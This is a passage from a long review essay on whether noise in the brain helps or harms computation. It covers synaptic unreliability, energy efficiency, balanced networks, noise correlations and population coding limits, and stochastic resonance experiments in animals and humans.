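where σ_δ² is the variance of the feedback and τ sets how slowly the synapse drifts back to its default values, μ_prior and σ²_prior. The uncertainty acts as a learning rate, so an uncertain synapse changes a lot and a confident one changes little. The uncertainty shrinks only when the input is active. Setting the average change in σ² to zero shows that, for a synapse well below its default uncertainty, σ² should fall roughly as one over the square root of the input's firing rate. On a logarithmic plot that is a slope of −0.5, and the slope in recordings from visual cortex is −0.62.

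That match depends on the assumption that a synapse's responses vary in line with its uncertainty. If they do, the rest of the brain could use the variability to judge how far to trust each synapse. But Malkin and colleagues showed that energy-saving synapses produce nearly the same pattern without their variability serving that purpose. On the Bayesian account, important synapses receive strong feedback that quickly reduces uncertainty about their strength, so the uncertainty σ falls with importance as h^(−1/2). A synapse sixteen times as important would have a quarter of the noise, compared with a half to a third on the energy account. This difference is too small to detect in present data, and settling the matter would take evidence on whether other parts of the brain use the variability to judge uncertainty.

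The data behind both accounts are limited. A reviewer of the paper pointed out that a synapse's variability had a correlation of only 0.52 with how much it learned and −0.26 with the firing rate of its input. Malkin and colleagues replied that they had meant the plots only as illustrations. They also conceded that the energy account does not by itself predict that noisier synapses learn faster. To get that result, they had to assume a training method that takes smaller steps at important connections, as most methods in machine learning do.

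### Random release and old memories

In *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma*, Schug, Benzing and Steger (2021) modelled failures more literally. Each connection had its own release probability and transmitted either its full strength or nothing. During training, the probability rose when the learning signal at that connection was large and fell when it was small, but never below 0.25. They used average connection strength to measure energy use, because synapses use most of their energy to reverse the flow of ions into the receiving cell.

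The trained networks carried more information about the digits per unit of energy than ordinary networks did. They concentrated their energy on a few connections with high release probabilities, and removing the other connections first did much less damage than removing connections at random. In a third set of networks, every connection had the same fixed release probability, equal to the trained networks' average. These needed more energy than the ordinary networks, which had no randomness. So the saving came from learning which connections to make reliable, rather than from random failure itself.

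The release probabilities also helped the networks retain earlier tasks, which artificial networks tend to overwrite as they learn new ones. Schug and colleagues multiplied the learning rate at each connection by 1 − p, where p is its release probability, so that reliable connections hardly changed, and they fixed a release probability permanently once it passed a threshold. They then taught the network to tell odd digits from even ones, two digits at a time. It retained the earlier pairs better than an ordinary network did, and better than a network without random release that used elastic weight consolidation, an established method of protecting important connections. On other tasks it did about as well as that method or better.

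In one control, the release probabilities still marked which connections were important and slowed their learning, but every connection released half the time. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on the digit-pair task and by 5.6 points on a harder one. This shows that varying the reliability of connections helps, but the control was just as random as the full model, so it cannot show that randomness is needed. Testing whether it is needed would require a network whose connections had the same importance scores but never failed. In a simpler, one-layer network, the advantage also shrank as the number of patterns to memorise approached the network's capacity.

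### Tests of the energy account since 2025

The most direct recent test uses old recordings. Malkin, O'Donnell and Houghton (2026), in *Energy budgets govern synaptic precision and its regulation during plasticity*, took five published data sets from visual cortex and hippocampus, which gave the average response of individual synapses and its variance before and after learning. They assumed that each synapse has an energy budget

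E = 0.95 (p/(1 − p))^(1/4) + 0.05 N,

where the first term is the cost of pumping out calcium and the second the upkeep of N release sites. The fourth root appears because the odds of release rise with the fourth power of the calcium concentration. A synapse that spends its budget in the best way then has a precision, the inverse of its variance at a given average strength, that grows as E⁵.

Synapses whose strength changed more also became more reliable than the simpler models predicted. Malkin and colleagues estimated each synapse's new energy budget from the size of the change, which predicted its new variance better than assuming a constant budget or a constant ratio of variance to average response. The fit was closer for lasting changes than for those that faded within minutes. But they did not measure energy. They calculated each starting budget from the synapse's average response and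 variance, so budget and precision are linked by definition. They did find that reliability increases with the size of the change in strength, but theories that don't involve energy, such as that of Aitchison and colleagues, also connect reliability with learning.

The fifth power is also a problem for this view. It implies that a synapse could halve its noise with only about a third more energy, whereas averaging over extra parts would take four times the energy. Synapses may still be noisy because the receiving neuron discards most of its input anyway, so extra reliability would bring too little benefit to justify even that small increase in energy. Levy and Baxter's argument for this depends on how little a neuron can pass on, not on reliability taking a lot of energy.

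Experiments that measure information directly give more convincing evidence on whether synapses save energy at all. In *Energy-efficient information transfer by visual pathway synapses*, Harris, Jolivet and colleagues (2015) studied the synapse that passes signals from the eye to the thalamus, which relays them to the cortex. In brain slices, they used an electronic circuit to make the synapse's current larger or smaller than normal. Larger currents carried more information, but the natural size carried the most information per unit of energy. A 2019 follow-up, *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses*, extended the work to the next synapse along the pathway.

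*Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance* (Stone, 2026) combined the 2015 measurements with the fifth-power law to predict how fast efficiency falls on either side of the natural size. The model has no adjustable parameters. At three times the natural size it predicts 70 per cent of peak efficiency, and the measured value is 73. At twelve times it predicts 29 per cent, against a measured 35. The largest error is at three-quarters of the natural size, where it predicts 95 per cent and the measured value is 65. Across all ten sizes it accounts for 77 per cent of the variation. The model assumes that efficiency peaks at the natural size, so it predicts only the shape of the curve. The 2015 experiments changed the strength of the synapse and not its failure rate, so they are evidence that synapses are efficient, but not that their failures are the reason.

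### Whether a saving counts as a benefit

If unreliable synapses let a brain do more with the same energy, then noise is an asset in the sense that the brain is better off with it, and evolution might have kept it for that reason. But the noise could still do nothing but harm to the computation itself. If reliability took no extra energy, the networks of Malkin and colleagues would end up with no noise and would be more accurate, whereas Feng and Du's claim that brains compute well because of their noise implies that a brain would lose something without it.

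Releasing less transmitter saves energy whether or not the release is random. In the example with ten release sites, the sites could take turns, with one releasing a vesicle at each spike. That would use as many vesicles as random release does on average, and all 32 bits would get through instead of 19. Random failure is therefore a crude way to save energy. Taking turns would require the sites to coordinate, however, and they may sit on different branches of the receiving neuron, so the coordinating signals might use more energy than they saved.

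Noise has one benefit that the energy account does not cover. Rusakov and colleagues agree that if a neuron could always set its threshold perfectly, it would transmit the most information with no noise at all. But a learning brain keeps changing the strengths of its synapses, so its thresholds are never quite right, and noise ensures that some weak signals still get through. Noise also makes a neuron respond more gradually, which lets it distinguish a wider range of inputs. Adjusting the threshold cannot do this. Even if reliability took no extra energy, removing the noise would remove this benefit, and whether the loss would outweigh the gain in precision depends on how far real thresholds are from their best values.

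## Whether variable brain activity is noise at all

The energy account and Feng and Du's view both assume that most of the brain's variability is random. Many neuroscientists doubt this. They think that recording all of a neuron's inputs would make it possible to predict much of the variation in its responses to the same picture.

### Reliable neurons with unknown inputs

The best-known evidence for this comes from Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski's *Reliability of spike timing in neocortical neurons* (1995), which compared how neurons in slices of rat cortex responded to fluctuating and constant injected currents. When the current fluctuated like natural input, a neuron repeated its spikes to within a millisecond from trial to trial. Under a constant current, the neuron's first spikes still lined up across trials, but the timing of later ones drifted until it varied widely.

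The difference comes from how fast the voltage approaches the threshold. A small disturbance shifts the moment of crossing by roughly the size of the disturbance divided by the speed of the rise. A disturbance of 0.2 millivolts makes the crossing about 2 milliseconds early or late if the voltage rises by 0.1 millivolts per millisecond, but only 0.1 milliseconds if it rises twenty times as fast. Under constant current the errors also accumulate, because each interval begins at the previous spike. After 25 spikes with independent errors of 2 milliseconds each, the timing is off by about 10 milliseconds.

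Natural input fluctuates, so most of the irregularity in a neuron's firing must come from that input rather than from how the neuron generates spikes. But Mainen and Sejnowski bypassed the synapses, so we can't infer from their result how much of the input is noise.

Carsen Stringer, Marius Pachitariu and colleagues found that some variable brain activity reflects what the animal is doing. For *Spontaneous behaviors drive multidimensional, brainwide activity* (2019), they recorded more than 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice and filmed the animals' faces. Even without a visual stimulus, the neurons fluctuated together in many distinct patterns, and the mice's facial movements predicted part of this activity. The activity continued when the mice saw pictures, and the responses to the pictures added to it, mostly in different combinations of neurons, so another brain area could in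 principle separate the two.

Whether the movement-related activity is noise depends on what the neurons represent. If they represent only the picture, the activity linked to a whisker twitch is noise, but if they represent both the picture and the movement, it is signal. The correlation with movement is compatible with both, since the visual cortex might use the information, perhaps to allow for the animal's own motion, or its activity might just reflect a general change in arousal. Behaviour also explained only part of the activity, and it cannot explain the release failures that Dürst and colleagues measured, because they used slices of hippocampus in a dish rather than a behaving animal.

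Decisions vary too. In *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* (2012), Jeffrey Beck, Wei Ji Ma and colleagues argued that in complex tasks this is mostly because brains use imperfect methods, which magnify variation already present in the input. Suppose an animal judges a distance from two cues whose errors have variances of 1 and 9. The best weighted average gives the better cue nine times the weight of the other, and its error has a variance of 0.9. The error of a plain average has a variance of 2.5. Plain averaging adds no randomness, but a researcher who assumed the animal used the best weights would blame the extra 1.6 on noise inside the brain.

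If the light reaching the eye and the state of the brain were the same on every trial, however, a brain that merely used the wrong method would make the same mistake every time. The argument therefore explains why behaviour can be much more variable than the senses, but not where the variation originally comes from.

### Irregular spikes in an accurate code

In 1993 William Softky and Christof Koch pointed out that cortical neurons fire far too irregularly for cells that simply add up many small inputs. If a neuron needs 100 inputs to reach its threshold and they arrive at random, the time it takes to fire varies by only about 10 per cent. But the intervals between real cortical spikes vary by about as much as their average length.

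Inhibition, input that lowers a neuron's voltage, can account for this. Suppose that over a short period a neuron gets an average of 1,000 excitatory inputs that each raise its voltage by 0.2 millivolts and 1,000 inhibitory inputs that each lower it by the same amount. On average they cancel, but if their numbers vary independently at random, the total has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √2,000, or about 9 millivolts. The voltage therefore often crosses a threshold 15 millivolts away, and the neuron fires at irregular times. Carl van Vreeswijk and Haim Sompolinsky showed in 1996 that a network balanced in this way is chaotic and fires irregularly even if its neurons and synapses are perfectly reliable.

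Sophie Denève and Christian Machens went further in *Efficient codes and balanced networks* (2016). If inhibition cancels excitation from moment to moment as well as on average, they argued, irregular spikes can form a very accurate code. Suppose a network has to keep track of a quantity x, and other brain areas estimate it as x̂, which goes up by D whenever any neuron in the network fires. A spike reduces the squared error only if

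(x − x̂ − D)² < (x − x̂)²,

which is true when x − x̂ is greater than D/2. So if every neuron's voltage follows the error x − x̂ and its threshold is D/2, a neuron fires only when its spike would help. The spike then inhibits the others, which no longer need to fire. When many neurons could do the job, tiny differences in voltage decide which one does, and on the next trial it may be another.

Spikes recorded from one cell in this network would look random. But if x required 100 spikes, the network's total would be within about half a spike of that, whereas the total from 100 neurons firing independently at random would typically be off by 10. Nearly all of the single cell's variability would be harmless because it would disappear when the whole population's spikes were added up.

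Some findings fit this account. Michael Okun and Ilan Lampl reported in 2008 that excitation and inhibition rise and fall together within milliseconds in neighbouring neurons of rat cortex. In 2019 Selmaan Chettih and Christopher Harvey used light to make single neurons fire in the visual cortex of mice. On average this suppressed nearby neurons, most strongly those with similar preferences, as the code requires for one neuron's spike to make firing by the others unnecessary. However, inhibition takes a millisecond or more to arrive, and a second neuron can fire in response to the same error in that time, so a real network would be less exact than the equation suggests.

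Michael London, Arnd Roth and colleagues drew a very different conclusion from the effect of a single spike. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise* (2010), they estimated that one extra spike in a neuron of rat cortex causes about 28 extra spikes in the cells it connects to. If each of those spikes did the same, there would be more than 20,000 extra spikes after three steps. They calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage fluctuate by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts, and that these fluctuations carry no information. They concluded that the cortex probably signals mainly through firing rates rather than the exact timing of spikes.

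The spread of one spike's effects does not by itself rule out an accurate balanced code. In Denève and Machens's network, an extra spike would also change which neurons fired from then on, but the others would fire less to compensate, and x̂ would soon be accurate again. The two accounts differ over whether an extra spike leads to more firing in the rest of the network or is offset by less. London and colleagues detected a rise in the firing of the surrounding network, while Chettih and Harvey found mostly suppression. The two studies looked at different brain areas in different species, so the question is open.

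Fluctuating background input may also be useful because it spreads out the voltages of a population, so that some neurons are always near threshold and can respond quickly to a shared signal. Revah, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding performance of cortical neurons*, found that a population's accuracy depends on the number and size of its cells and on how long the background fluctuations stay correlated. In one layer of the area of mouse cortex that processes touch from the whiskers, dendrite size and background correlations closely matched the number of neurons. This match could mean that the background helps these cells encode touch, or only that they have adapted to it.

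### Fluctuations as a measure of uncertainty

Maass proposed that a network spends time on each interpretation in proportion to its probability. Under this sampling hypothesis, the network's variability carries information about its uncertainty. The hypothesis predicts that a neuron's activity should vary less when the evidence is clearer.

Gergő Orbán, Pietro Berkes and colleagues tested it in *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex* (2016). In their model, a neuron's voltage stands for how strongly a feature, such as an edge at a certain angle, is present in part of an image. A simplified version shows what follows. Let the strength of the feature be y, which varies between images with an average of zero and a variance of 1, and let the eye receive cy plus noise of variance 1, where c is the contrast. The variance of the best estimate of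 y is then

1/(1 + c²).

The neuron's variability is 1 with no contrast, 0.5 at a contrast of 1, and 0.1 at a contrast of 3. The formula does not contain y, so turning the edge to another angle changes the neuron's average response but not its variability. Orbán and colleagues compared their fuller model with published recordings and some new analyses. The model reproduced the fall in variability when a stimulus appears, the way variability depends on the stimulus, and the pattern of correlations between neurons.

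But a network can produce the same fall in variability without representing any probabilities. Kanaka Rajan, Larry Abbott and Haim Sompolinsky showed in 2010 that a strong input can suppress chaotic activity in a simulated network, because the input takes control of neurons that were driving one another. The sampling hypothesis also has a rival, published by Ma, Beck and colleagues in 2006, in which the size of a population's response encodes certainty. More spikes mean less uncertainty, so certainty can be read without measuring how much the activity fluctuates over time.

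Sampling takes time, which is a difficulty. To estimate a probability of one half to within about 10 percentage points, a network needs 25 independent samples. If its activity takes 20 milliseconds to move to an unrelated pattern, collecting them takes half a second, longer than people need to recognise many objects. Several groups of neurons could sample in parallel, but this would use more cells.

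A stricter test uses the activity of a brain that sees nothing. Averaged over all the images an animal meets, its beliefs about what is present should equal its expectations before it looks:

Σ P(feature | image) P(image) = P(feature).

With no image, the network should sample from those expectations, so spontaneous activity should resemble the average response to natural scenes. Berkes, Orbán and colleagues reported in 2011 that this resemblance increased as ferrets grew up. But experience cannot be the only source of it. Nautilus' *Why the Brain Is So Noisy*, an interview with a neuroscientist, describes spontaneous patterns that are highly structured before an animal's eyes open, some of which later become attached to real stimuli.

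Other results fit the hypothesis less well. In an area of the monkey brain that helps process moving images, spontaneous and evoked activity were less alike than in earlier areas, according to a press release from the University of Tokyo. The mouse recordings of Stringer and colleagues, where responses to pictures lay mostly in separate combinations of neurons from ongoing activity, are also hard to reconcile with the simple version of the hypothesis. A defender could say that only part of the activity consists of samples and that signals about movement are added to it. That may well be true, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test until someone specifies which part.

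### Why averaging stops helping

Whatever causes the fluctuations, they do the most harm when neurons share them. Suppose each of N neurons fluctuates with variance σ² and every pair has a noise correlation of ρ. The variance of their sum is made up of N terms of σ², one for each neuron, and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by N² gives the variance of their average:

σ²[(1 − ρ)/N + ρ].

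The first part vanishes as N grows, but the second stays. With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.1:

| Neurons | Variance of the average if independent | Variance of the average if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.109 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1009 |

In 1994, Ehud Zohary, Michael Shadlen and William Newsome reported an average correlation of about 0.12 between pairs of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. They argued that even an unlimited number of these neurons would be no better than ten independent ones, which suggested that the brain gains little by pooling more than about a hundred cells.

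The argument that correlations are harmful assumes that the brain averages neurons' responses. If one neuron prefers horizontal lines and another vertical ones, the difference between their responses is more useful, and its variance is 2σ²(1 − ρ). A positive correlation then helps, because subtraction removes the noise the neurons share. *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations* (2021) reviews how theorists moved from that early argument to more general conditions under which correlations help or hurt. A common rule of thumb is that noise correlations hurt when they have the same sign as the signal correlation, the tendency of two neurons to respond to the same stimuli, and help when the signs differ.

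Mahuas, Buffet and colleagues (2025), in *Strong, but not Weak, Noise Correlations are Beneficial for Population Coding*, found an exception to the rule. They recorded from one type of output cell in a rat's retina while showing the retina a flickering checkerboard, drifting gratings and moving discs. Noise correlations between neighbouring cells stayed much the same across stimuli, probably because direct electrical connections cause them, but signal correlations changed. The rule held for the gratings. With the checkerboard, noise correlations mostly reduced the information. With the discs, both kinds of correlation were positive and about equally strong, and the noise correlations increased the information.

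For modest correlations, the gain in information is roughly proportional to

ρₙ(ρₙ − βρₛ),

where ρₙ is the noise correlation, ρₛ the signal correlation and β a number that is close to 1 for unreliable neurons and falls towards zero for reliable ones. With β = 1 and ρₛ = 0.4, a noise correlation of 0.2 loses information and one of 0.6 gains it. Shared noise makes the sum of two responses less reliable and the difference more reliable, and when it is strong enough the second effect wins. In a large population, this sharpens fine details at the expense of broad features, which the cells already encode well.

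This comparison is with equally noisy neurons that fluctuate independently. Strongly correlated neurons have less total randomness than these. When Mahuas and colleagues also held total randomness constant, correlated noise was still sometimes better than independent noise, but only if the noise correlation exceeded 2ρₛ/(1 + ρₛ²), or 0.69 in the example. Neither comparison suggests that a retina does better with noise than without it.

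### Whether shared noise limits the visual cortex

Some shared noise is much harder to remove. If jitter in the input makes a vertical grating look tilted by one degree, every neuron in the visual cortex responds as it would to a tilted grating, and no way of combining their responses can undo the error. Theorists call such correlations information-limiting. They can limit how accurately the angle can be read from the neurons' responses even when they are tiny compared with other shared fluctuations.

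To look for a ceiling on the information a population of neurons can carry, researchers usually measure Fisher information, which indicates how finely an ideal observer could tell similar stimuli apart. It grows linearly with the number of neurons if they are independent. Mutual information, measured in bits, is less suitable because it levels off even when neurons are independent. For example, eight possible directions of motion amount to at most three bits, however many neurons there are. *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (2026) found this levelling off in mouse cortex, mouse hippocampus and salamander retina using a model with no noise correlations.

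If there is a ceiling I∞ and each neuron would otherwise add an amount c, the Fisher information in N neurons is

I(N) = 1/(1/(cN) + 1/I∞).

Rumyantsev, Lecoq and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental bounds on the fidelity of sensory cortical coding*, tested an equivalent formula on mice that watched gratings tilted 30 degrees to the left or right. Using a microscope with 16 laser beams, they recorded between 1,031 and 2,191 neurons at once in each of five animals. They then shuffled the trials separately for each neuron, which preserves each cell's variability but destroys the correlations between cells. Information rose linearly with the number of neurons in the shuffled data but flattened out at around 1,000 neurons in the real data.

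The largest shared fluctuation was about ten times stronger than any other, but it had almost no effect on how well the population could distinguish the two gratings, because it changed the population's activity in a direction nearly perpendicular to the difference between its responses to them. A much weaker fluctuation, usually the third largest, pointed along that difference and limited how well the population could tell the gratings apart. The average correlation between pairs of cells, about 0.06, is therefore a poor guide to how much information a population can carry.

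Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, recorded 273 to 386 neurons at a time in mice watching gratings drift in eight directions. As more neurons were included, information about direction grew more slowly than in shuffled data. They extrapolated that tens of thousands of the hundreds of thousands of neurons in the recorded area would hold 95 per cent of the information it encodes about direction. Most neurons carried some of this information, but much of it was redundant.

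These two results are closer than they look. By the formula, a population reaches half the ceiling when N = I∞/c and 95 per cent of it at 19 times that number. With the values Rumyantsev and colleagues fitted, the halfway point is about 400 to 750 neurons, so reaching 95 per cent would take roughly 8,000 to 14,000. Their curves had flattened but were still well short of the ceiling at 1,000 neurons.

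Carsen Stringer, Michalis Michaelos and colleagues recorded far more cells, up to 50,000 at once, for *High-precision coding in visual cortex* (2021). From this activity they could tell apart gratings that differed by only 0.35 degrees, almost a hundred times finer than mice manage in behavioural tests. Variation in the visual cortex also did not explain the variation in the animals' choices. The researchers concluded that the mice's perception is limited by how the rest of the brain uses these signals, much as Beck and colleagues had argued.

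From recordings of the cortex with gratings tilted by 6 degrees, Rumyantsev and colleagues calculated that a mouse should just be able to distinguish tilts of 2.4 degrees either way, close to the 2.3 implied by behavioural studies. They thought such close agreement was probably a coincidence, and the behavioural figure comes from measurements of how fine a pattern mice can see, not how well they judge tilt. In studies listed by Kafashan and colleagues, direct tests of mice give thresholds from 6.6 degrees to as much as 40. At the upper end of that range, noise in the visual cortex could hardly be what limits the animal.

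Precision can be high and still have a ceiling. This can be tested by dividing the recorded neurons into two halves and decoding the stimulus from each. Information-limiting noise causes errors that agree between the halves, unlike private noise. In the large recordings by Stringer and colleagues, the errors agree slightly, which implies a shared error of about 0.8 degrees when the gratings cover all orientations and about 0.3 degrees when they cover only a 4-degree range. Ordinary decoding from about 1,000 of the same neurons gives an error of around 4 degrees, so earlier studies probably overestimated the limit because they had fewer cells. The split-half method gives a shared error of about 8 degrees in the cells that track which way a mouse is facing, so the ceiling on precision can be much lower elsewhere in the brain.

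*Population coding under the scale-invariance of high-dimensional noise* disputes that there is a limit to the information the visual cortex can encode. The information along each pattern of shared noise is the squared signal along that pattern divided by the noise variance along it. The squared signal grows in proportion to the number of neurons, N. If the noise variance does too, the ratio stays fixed, as Rumyantsev and colleagues found for the fluctuation that limited information in their mice. If the variance grows only as √N, the ratio also grows as √N, so quadrupling the neurons doubles the information. In the mouse recordings the paper analyses, the small noise components that overlap with the signal grow more slowly than N, so information would increase without limit.

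The information that visual cortex carries about an image cannot grow without limit as more neurons are counted, because it comes from the eye, which supplies a finite amount. A scaling law that predicts unlimited growth must therefore break down in a large enough population. It could still be accurate up to the size of a mouse's visual cortex, in which case the limit would come from the eye and not from noise that the cortex adds.

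### Correlations that grow with learning

Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*, found that learning a task increased the variability that neurons share. If this variability is harmful noise, learning should reduce it. The team recorded from area V4, a middle stage of visual processing, while two monkeys spent weeks learning to tell apart two orientations in noisy images. Each monkey learned two such tasks. Redundancy, measured as the Fisher information in shuffled data minus that in the real data, started near zero. By the end of training, about half of each neuron's information was also present in the other recorded neurons.

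As this happened, the total information in the recorded populations rose, but the information in individual neurons rose faster. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the neurons represent beliefs, which combine input from the eyes with expectations sent back from later areas. Once a monkey has learned that the whole image has one orientation, evidence from one part of it bears on every other part, and neurons that used to work separately begin to share information. In a simulation of 256 neurons, this sharing slightly reduced the information in the whole population but increased it in small groups, which would help a later area that reads only some of the cells.

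In three of the four cases, redundancy was higher during the task than when the same neurons responded to passively viewed images on the same day. This makes feedback a likelier cause than permanent rewiring of the path from the eye. But the feedback may not carry beliefs of the kind Liu and colleagues describe. It could instead carry the monkey's developing decision back to V4. Each neuron would then also come to carry more information about the stimulus, because a trained monkey is usually right, and redundancy would also build up during a trial. Distinguishing these explanations would require a test in which the monkey's expectations differ from its final choice.

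*Guided by Noise* proposes that shared variability marks the information that a brain area passes on to others. Its circuit model amplifies sensory signals that align with the shared fluctuations, with no loss of accuracy. In recordings from several brain areas and tasks, the strongest shared fluctuation aligns with information that the task requires. Rumyantsev and colleagues found instead that the strongest fluctuation was nearly perpendicular to the signal, but their mice only watched the gratings and had nothing to decide. If tasks reshape shared variability as much as they did in Liu and colleagues' monkeys, recordings from idle animals may be a poor guide to how much of it is noise during a task.

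## What happens when noise is added to or removed from animals

Recordings show how much a brain's activity varies, but not whether the animal would do better with less variation. To find out, experimenters have to change the amount of noise and measure how well the animal senses, learns or chooses. Noise is easy to add but hard to remove, because most of it arises in the same synapses that carry the signal.

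### A badly placed threshold

A simple detector shows how stochastic resonance works. Suppose it fires whenever its input exceeds 1.0, and the signal it should detect has a strength of 0.8. Without noise the detector never fires, so it is useless. If we add noise that follows a bell curve with an average of zero, the noise sometimes pushes the input over the threshold, and it does so more often when the signal is present. We can score the detector by the probability that it fires with the signal minus the probability that it fires without it:

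Φ((s − θ)/σ) − Φ(−θ/σ).

Here s is the signal strength, θ is the threshold, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed variable falls below a point z standard deviations above its mean.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Fires with signal, threshold 1.0 | Fires without signal, threshold 1.0 | Difference, threshold 1.0 | Difference, threshold 0.4 |
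|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

With a threshold of 1.0, the detector works best at a moderate noise level. Weak noise seldom lifts the signal over the threshold, and strong noise makes the detector fire whether or not there is a signal. Noise helps this detector only because its threshold is too high. With the threshold lowered to 0.4, halfway between no signal and the signal, the detector is perfect without noise, and any noise makes it worse.

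The biologist Jakob Tougaard argued on these grounds that stochastic resonance is a poor strategy for detecting anything. Lawrence Ward and colleagues replied with model neurons in which noise helped for reasons beyond a misplaced threshold. Tougaard accepted that noise could make up for distortions in how a neuron generates spikes, but maintained that noise in the input always makes a signal harder to detect for a receiver that uses all of that input.

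McDonnell and Abbott (2009), in *What Is Stochastic Resonance?*, review this exchange and side mostly with Ward. They define stochastic resonance broadly, as any case in which randomness improves signal processing, and argue that the best noiseless design may be impossible for evolution to build. Their main example is a population of neurons that all receive the same signal. Suppose 100 detectors all have a threshold of 1.0. Without noise, none fires for a signal of 0.8 or 0.9, and all fire for 1.1 or 1.2. If each has its own noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 34, 42, 58 and 66 fire for those four signals, so the number that fire indicates the signal's strength.

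Spreading the thresholds evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 would do the same job more exactly, with 30, 40, 60 and 70 detectors firing every time. McDonnell and Abbott accept that noise stops helping once a population has the best possible settings, but they doubt that real neurons could find those settings. They think a simple population that relies on noise would perform almost as well as possible under a wide range of conditions. Their doubt fits Rusakov and colleagues' argument that learning keeps moving neurons' thresholds away from their best values.

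### Crayfish, crickets and paddlefish

Crayfish have hairs on their tail fans that sense water movement. In 1993 John Douglass, Frank Moss and colleagues moved part of a tail fan back and forth 55.2 times a second, added varying amounts of random motion, and recorded the spikes of 11 nerve cells. The regular movement stood out most clearly in the spikes at an intermediate noise level. *Stochastic Resonance*, a page from the Center for Neurodynamics, which Moss directed, describes this as the first demonstration of the effect in a biological system.

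Jacob Levin and John Miller reported a similar result in 1996 for crickets, which sense air currents with hairs on their rear appendages. All 14 cells they tested signalled a weak 23-hertz vibration more clearly at some level of added noise. But when the signal alone was strong enough to make the cells fire, added noise always reduced the information in their spikes, as it does for the detector with the lower threshold.

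In *Use of behavioural stochastic resonance by paddlefish for feeding*, Russell, Wilkens and Moss (1999) tested whether noise could help a whole animal. Paddlefish live in muddy rivers and find water fleas by sensing the fleas' weak electric fields with tens of thousands of receptors on their long snouts. The researchers filmed four young fish feeding, one at a time, in a stream of water in the dark. During alternate eight-minute periods, they passed a randomly varying electric current through the water.

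With noise of 0.5 microvolts per centimetre, the fish struck at fleas further above and below their snouts. The variance of the vertical distance was about 1.6 times its value without noise, so the typical distance grew by roughly a quarter. Noise at least ten times stronger made the fish strike only at nearby fleas, and at 50 microvolts per centimetre they almost stopped feeding. The fish showed no sign of being startled when the noise began, and strong noise did not change the fleas' electrical signals, so neither arousal nor livelier prey explains the wider range very well.

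The fish did not reliably catch more food with the wider range. Two of the four caught about 50 per cent more fleas per minute at the best noise level, but the other two caught no more, and the difference across the group was not statistically significant. Russell and colleagues still concluded that stochastic resonance in sensory systems is an evolutionary adaptation, partly because swarms of water fleas produce electrical noise, which the researchers could detect 5 centimetres away. They did not test whether this natural noise widens the range at which fish strike. A fish inside a swarm has prey close by and should gain little from a longer range, though a fish approaching the edge of a swarm might gain more.

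Even if paddlefish do benefit from noise in the wild, that noise comes from their prey, not their brains. McDonnell and Abbott make a similar point about the crayfish and cricket experiments, in which the researchers supplied both the signal and the noise from outside. The results show that the cells respond nonlinearly to their input, but not that they use their own noise.

Pantazelou, Dames and colleagues (1995), in *Temperature Dependence and the Role of Internal Noise in Signal Transduction Efficiency*, came closer to testing this by changing the temperature of crayfish receptors, and so the amount of noise inside them. As the temperature rose, the internal noise and the signal-to-noise ratio of the cells' output increased together until the ratio peaked, and at higher temperatures both fell. But temperature also changes how fast ion channels open and how cells use energy, so warmth may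 have improved the signal and increased the noise separately. The result also lacks the most telling feature of stochastic resonance, a decline in performance when there is too much noise.

McDonnell and Abbott call for an experiment that removes an animal's healthy internal noise, changes nothing else, and shows that the animal performs worse. They suggest that disease might provide such an experiment. Deaf ears lack several sources of random activity found in a healthy auditory nerve, and some engineers have proposed restoring this randomness through cochlear implants, which stimulate the nerve electrically. In a small trial, two people with implants detected faint tones better when the researchers added noise, but only tones below 300 hertz. But deafness also destroys the cells that pass sound to the nerve, so this is not a clean test of what a healthy ear would lose without its noise.

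### Random currents through the skull

Transcranial random noise stimulation adds electrical noise to the human brain by passing a weak, randomly fluctuating current between two electrodes on the scalp. If the brain responds like the detector with its threshold at 1.0, performance should rise and then fall as the current gets stronger.

Some trials fit this. In *Stochastic resonance enhances the rate of evidence accumulation* (van der Groen, Tang and colleagues, 2018), noise over the visual cortex improved people's decisions about the direction of moving dots. In *Modulation of Visual Contrast Sensitivity with tRNS across the Visual System* (Potok, Post and colleagues, 2023), 24 people said in which quarter of a screen a faint striped patch had appeared for 40 milliseconds. With a 0.75 milliamp current over the visual cortex, they could detect patches with about 9 per cent less contrast than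 without it. At 1 milliamp the improvement was about 6 per cent, which was not quite statistically significant. Many participants could feel the current on their skin, but the effect remained after a statistical adjustment for this.

Potok and colleagues also looked for the best dose for each person. In the first block of trials, each person's best dose lowered the contrast they needed by an average of 18 per cent. In the second block, the same dose lowered it by only 4.5 per cent, and in a session about five months later it did not help at all. A person's best dose in the first block was also not reliably their best in the second. Much of the 18 per cent therefore came from picking the best result among several noisy measurements.

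The same problem affects research on balance, where experimenters pass noisy current through the inner ear's motion-sensing organs. Many had reported that people sway less at their own best noise level. Assländer, Giboin and colleagues (2021), in *No evidence for stochastic resonance effects on standing balance*, tested 21 healthy young people at eight noise levels and at a baseline with no noise. In 75 to 95 per cent of trials, people swayed less than at baseline at one or more noise levels. But if noise had no effect and sway simply varied between measurements, at least one noise level would still beat the baseline 89 per cent of the time, because the baseline has only a one in nine chance of being the lowest of the nine measurements. Only 10 to 33 per cent of trials showed the rise and fall in performance that stochastic resonance predicts. The results might differ for patients with poor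 balance, who have more room to improve.

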